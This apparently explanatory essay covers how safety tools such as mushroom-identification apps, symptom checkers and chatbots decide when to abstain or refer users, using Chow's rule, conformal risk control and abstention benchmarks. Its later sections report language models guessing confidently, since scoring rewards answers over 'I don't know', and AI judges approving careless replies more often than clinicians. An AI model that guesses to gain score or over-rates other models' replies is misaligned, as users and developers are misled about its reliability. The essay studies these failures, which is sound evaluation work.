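The upper limit of 90% looks dangerously high, since someone who is 85% likely to be having a heart attack shouldn't be talking to a nurse line. It is this high because the flat cost of 1 assumes that the nurse never makes a mistake and the call takes no time. If the nurse misses 5% of emergencies, a call costs 1 + 50*p*. The upper limit then falls to 15%, while the lower limit hardly changes. Any delay would lower the upper limit further.

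For mushrooms, the alternative to abstaining is "do not eat it", which costs at most a meal. Counting a wasted meal as 1 and a poisoning as 1,000, abstaining is worthwhile only if it costs less than

$$\frac{C_{FN}\,C_{FP}}{C_{FN}+C_{FP}} = \frac{1{,}000}{1{,}001}$$

or just under one meal. Showing the mushroom to a pharmacist on the way home might cost a third of a meal. In that case the forager should eat it if the probability of danger is below 0.03%, throw it away above 67%, and ask the pharmacist in between. If the nearest expert is an hour's drive away, it is cheaper to throw away every doubtful mushroom. An app that answers "I can't tell" gains nothing over a warning if the forager discards the mushroom, and does harm if the forager eats a poisonous one.

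The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they can't be known exactly in practice and describes methods that use the ROC curve instead. The lower limit is especially hard to check. By the rule of three, confirming that cases rated below 0.1% are that safe requires observing about 3,000 of them with no emergencies.

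### Counting what happens to the referred cases

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard measures for a tool that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of cases the tool answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. It reports both because a model can achieve a low selective risk by declining every hard question.

To plot risk against coverage, a tester ranks the cases by the tool's confidence in its answers, starts with only the highest-ranked cases, and adds the rest step by step. If risk rises with coverage, the confidence score is useful. If the curve is flat, using the score to decide when to decline is no better than declining at random. Two tools can be compared only at the same coverage. For safety advice, the risk to plot is the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong.

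Even a good curve covers only the cases the tool answered. Suppose 10,000 people consult a symptom checker and 100 of them have an emergency. If it answers everyone, it misses 10. A new version refers 2,000 people to a nurse, including 40 with an emergency, 8 of whom the old version would have missed. (For simplicity, everyone follows the tool's verdicts and the nurse makes no mistakes.)

| | Answers everyone | Refers 2,000, all call | Refers 2,000, a quarter don't call |
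|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Emergencies told "it can wait" | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Sensitivity among answered cases | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Referred emergencies that get no help | – | 0 | 10 |
| All emergencies that get no help | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The versions in the last two columns have the same coverage and sensitivity, but one prevents eight disasters and the other adds two. Referral helps here only if more than four in five of the referred emergencies reach the nurse. That is not a safe assumption, because many people don't act on a tool's warnings.

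*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) gives a similar list of what an evaluation should contain. Besides risk–coverage curves, the list includes whether a model would have made more errors on the cases it declines than on the rest, and how much a doctor's review improves the declined cases. In the paper's own test, models graded answers to clinical questions and could abstain. Doctors abstained more often on harder questions, but the two models that agreed best with the doctors never abstained, so they flagged none of their mistakes for review.

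### How a tool can decide when to decline

The usual method, selective prediction, gives each answer a confidence score and withholds answers that score too low. An image classifier can use the probability it assigns to its top species. For a chatbot, a simple substitute is to ask each question twice and withhold the answer if the two responses are inconsistent. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with 4,326 factual questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Their scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of the questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Asking twice can't catch an error that the model makes both times, as it might with a death cap that looks like an edible species in the photograph.

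The developer still has to choose a threshold. Conformal risk control, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced, chooses it from data and keeps the expected loss below a limit α. For a mushroom app, the loss could be 1 when the app calls a dangerous mushroom safe and 0 otherwise. The developer collects *n* dangerous specimens that were not in the training data, starts with a setting at which the app calls nothing safe, and relaxes it as far as possible while

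$$\frac{\text{misses}+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 treats the next user's mushroom as a miss, which is the worst case. The guarantee is that the app will call the next dangerous mushroom safe with a probability of at most α, however poor its probabilities are. (A poor app will satisfy this by calling almost nothing safe.)

With 999 dangerous specimens and no misses, α can be as low as 0.1%. The rule of three required about 3,000 specimens for the same figure because it gives 95% confidence about one particular tool, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over all the sets of specimens the developer might have collected. More than a third of developers who followed the conformal procedure with 999 specimens would get an app whose true miss rate was above 0.1%.

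The guarantee is also an average over mushrooms. An app could catch every fly agaric, miss many of the rarer deadly species, and still have an overall miss rate of 1%. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) extends the guarantee to separate groups of cases, which could be groups of species. The original method also requires a loss that never rises as the app becomes more cautious. The miss rate meets this requirement, but the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong may rise or fall. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for such measures and applies them to image classifiers that can decline to answer.

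All of this assumes that the specimens and the next user's mushroom are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have arrived in any order, as if drawn from the same pool. Suppose an app catches every distinctive poisonous species but misses 10% of look-alikes. If a tenth of the developer's poisonous specimens are look-alikes, its miss rate is 1%. If four fifths of the poisonous mushrooms that foragers photograph are look-alikes, the miss rate in use is 8%, and the 1% guarantee no longer holds, even though the app hasn't changed.

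The standard correction is to weight each specimen by how much more common its kind is in use than in the collection. In this example, each look-alike would count eight times. But the developer has to know the weights, and no weight can make up for a species missing from the collection. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) adds that large weights may require a larger collection, and that capping them generally biases the estimate. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) handles gradual drift and sudden changes, and *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) studies how to detect violations after release. Developers can monitor misses only if they later learn the correct answers, which makers of mushroom apps rarely do.

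Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every abstention, but an expert may be excellent on some cases and no better than the tool on others. A system that learns to defer estimates, for each case, whether the person who would receive it is likely to do better than the tool. A mycologist with the specimen in hand can settle many cases that an app can't, but may be unable to do so from the same blurred photo the app received. The training data must therefore include the experts' decisions, made under the conditions in which they will work, and the system may need retraining when different people take over.

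Apps need a separate way to handle species they weren't trained on. An ordinary classifier divides all the probability among the species on its list, so it labels a deadly mushroom that isn't on the list as one of the listed species, sometimes with high confidence. To detect unlisted species, developers can add an "unknown" class or measure how much a photograph differs from everything in the training data. To test either method, they can leave several poisonous species out of the training data and count how often the app calls them edible.

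### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary scoring trains language models to guess. On most tests, a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than declining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

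OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show the effect on the same 4,326 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer and to state the penalty in the question. A model with a probability *q* of being right then gains by answering only if

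$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to *q* > *t*. A threshold of 75% implies a penalty of 3 points, and 90% a penalty of 9. This is the same arithmetic that sets the warning threshold from the cost ratio, except that it treats all wrong answers alike. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish between errors of different severity. A test of safety advice would need a much larger penalty for a false "safe" than for a false alarm. They also concede that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that obeys one in a test may not work out for itself that a question about mushrooms calls for more caution than one about film stars. (Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI.)

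The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's guessing it explains. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some more direct evidence in *AbstentionBench*. They tested successive training stages of one open model and found that it became worse at abstaining after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

### Whether models abstain when they should

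AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no proper answer because, for example, a detail is missing or a premise is false. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained to reason at length abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Their reasoning often included doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. On MediQ, a set of medical questions, models almost never abstained when they should have. An instruction describing when to abstain helped. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models have since overtaken them.

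Studies published in 2026 that tested models on medical questions found similar problems, though some of the models were older. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key details from exam questions and, separately, added an option to abstain. Adding the option affected the models' uncertainty far more than removing the details did. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) also removed clinical information. GPT-4o abstained most often, in 38% of cases, and GPT-5 chose a wrong answer in 81% of cases even though it could have abstained.

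Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and checked whether the reply acknowledged the gap, asked about it or at least avoided a confident conclusion. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote each one. The stricter clinician found 52% appropriate and the other 70%, while four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. A developer who relies on an AI judge may therefore think a chatbot is more careful than it is. The test is rough, because many of the cuts fell in the middle of a word and 14 of the 33 different messages the clinicians saw were still answerable. When the replies were limited to those answering clinical questions that did lack information, the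 clinicians approved slightly fewer, 46% and 68%.

A model that abstains often can still fail to abstain when it should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, while the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49% and ChatGPT Astra 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised these rates by only five percentage points on average. The differences between models thus reflect general caution much more than an ability to notice that no option was right.

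Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same in small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% then lowered the rate by less than one point, when it should have raised it. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more in nearly every case as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

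For a safety tool, this suggests keeping the threshold outside the model, in ordinary software that compares a confidence score with a fixed number. Moon also tested this approach, which ensured that coverage could never rise as the threshold rose. But at a threshold of 75%, a confidence score calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse on another set than the simple "I abstain" instruction. The guarantees of conformal risk control also fail when the cases differ from those used for calibration.

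Asking for the missing fact is often better than declining. Sadi and colleagues removed the key reference from 142 factual questions, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became a question about "this chief". Five open models asked for clarification or declined 34% of the time. They answered the rest and got 52% of those wrong. The researchers had to relabel 247 replies because human raters had at first marked many of the requests for clarification as wrong answers. A benchmark with that flaw would give tools lower scores for the safest behaviour.

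The leading commercial models seem to be better at asking for missing information. In *PSEBench* (2026), a test of triage for patient safety events, the Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models usually asked roughly one question for each missing fact, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash often didn't ask. Three models specialised in medicine almost never asked. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), however, describes 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which leading models became no more cautious as the patient revealed less.

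Models' factual knowledge has improved a great deal. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones on its test of difficult factual questions. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version that Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% right and had a net score of 67. That implies that, per 100 questions, it answered about 12 wrongly and declined or only partly answered 9. It therefore gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon, that share was only 4%. But a tiny model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest share, 8%, presumably because it declines most questions, so a low share doesn't prove that a model is useful.

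With a penalty of 9 points per error, Fable's answers would score about −29 points per 100 questions, worse than declining every question. Nobody had told Fable about such a penalty, and it might have answered more cautiously if they had.

Developers can also train models directly to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to refuse unanswerable questions and name what is missing. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes training models to attach a calibrated confidence to each answer. Neither method would determine how cautious a tool should be about a mushroom, which still depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

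### Designs in use

Some apps, such as the Danish fungi app, list likely species and leave the user to judge edibility. That suits naturalists, but a forager can look up in seconds whether the first species is edible, and then decide to eat the mushroom without applying any threshold to the chance that it is deadly. If the app gives an edible species a 60% chance and the death cap 30%, the edible one comes first. Moving any plausible deadly species to the top, as the winner of FungiCLEF 2024 did, would make the list safer.

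Another option is for the app to ask for more photographs. A picture of the stem base can settle a question that no picture of the cap could, so the app should request that view and give no verdict until it has it. It should also judge all the pictures together, so that a user can't keep submitting new ones until one gets the verdict "edible".

For symptoms, developers can add fixed rules that show an emergency number whenever a message contains certain combinations of words, such as chest pain with sweating or breathlessness. The same words always trigger the same alert, so a tester can check every rule, and mentioning an irrelevant blood test can't remove the alert, as it did with ChatGPT's suicide banner. Such rules will miss a person who writes that an elephant is sitting on his chest. They are therefore safest as an addition to the model's own judgement, used to add alerts but not to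 cancel those the model gives.

Referring users directly to a poison centre makes most sense after somebody has eaten the mushroom, when a call before any symptoms appear may get the person treated early. If nobody has eaten it, the meal isn't worth the time and effort a call would take from the forager and the centre. An app can separate the two situations by asking whether anyone has eaten any. If someone has, the app should give the centre's number and tell the user to keep the leftovers and the photographs. Otherwise, it only needs to display "do not eat it".

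### When declining does more harm than answering

Users may infer a verdict even when a tool gives none. If an app warns about some mushrooms and says "I can't tell" about others, a forager may take the second answer as mild reassurance, although the doubtful mushrooms are more dangerous than average. Likewise, in the symptom example, 2% of the referred people had an emergency, compared with 0.75% of the others. The wording should therefore state what to do, as in "treat this as poisonous", rather than describe the tool's uncertainty, because people respond inconsistently to such descriptions. An evaluation can measure how users interpret a refusal by counting how many eat the mushroom or stay at home after the tool declines.

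People may also turn to a less careful tool. In the example, the careful tool would have missed 8 of the 40 referred emergencies had it answered. If everyone it referred went to another chatbot instead, declining would do harm only if that chatbot missed more than one in five of these difficult cases. Some free apps may well be that bad. A tool that declines could reduce the temptation to try one by explaining which feature it couldn't detect in the photograph and why another app couldn't detect it from the same photograph either.

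The most serious objection is overload, which the French poison centres have already experienced. In the example, the nurse takes 2,000 calls to find 40 emergencies, or 50 calls for each. Each week, 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT. If it referred one in a thousand of them, it would generate 300,000 calls a week.

Chow's rule can take this into account, because a crowded line raises the cost of each call. If queues raised the cost of a nurse call from 1 to 5, the tool should refer only people whose risk is between 0.5% and 50%, and at a cost of 9.9 or more it should refer nobody. But a developer who counts only the caller's own time will set $C_A$ too low, since most of the cost falls on the other people waiting. To address this, the service could limit the share of cases that a tool may refer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes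 this approach, called bounded abstention, in which the software minimises the cost of its errors while keeping its refusals below a fixed rate. A nurse line that can take 500 calls would then get the 500 cases in which a call is likely to help most, and the tool would have to give the other 1,500 people a verdict.
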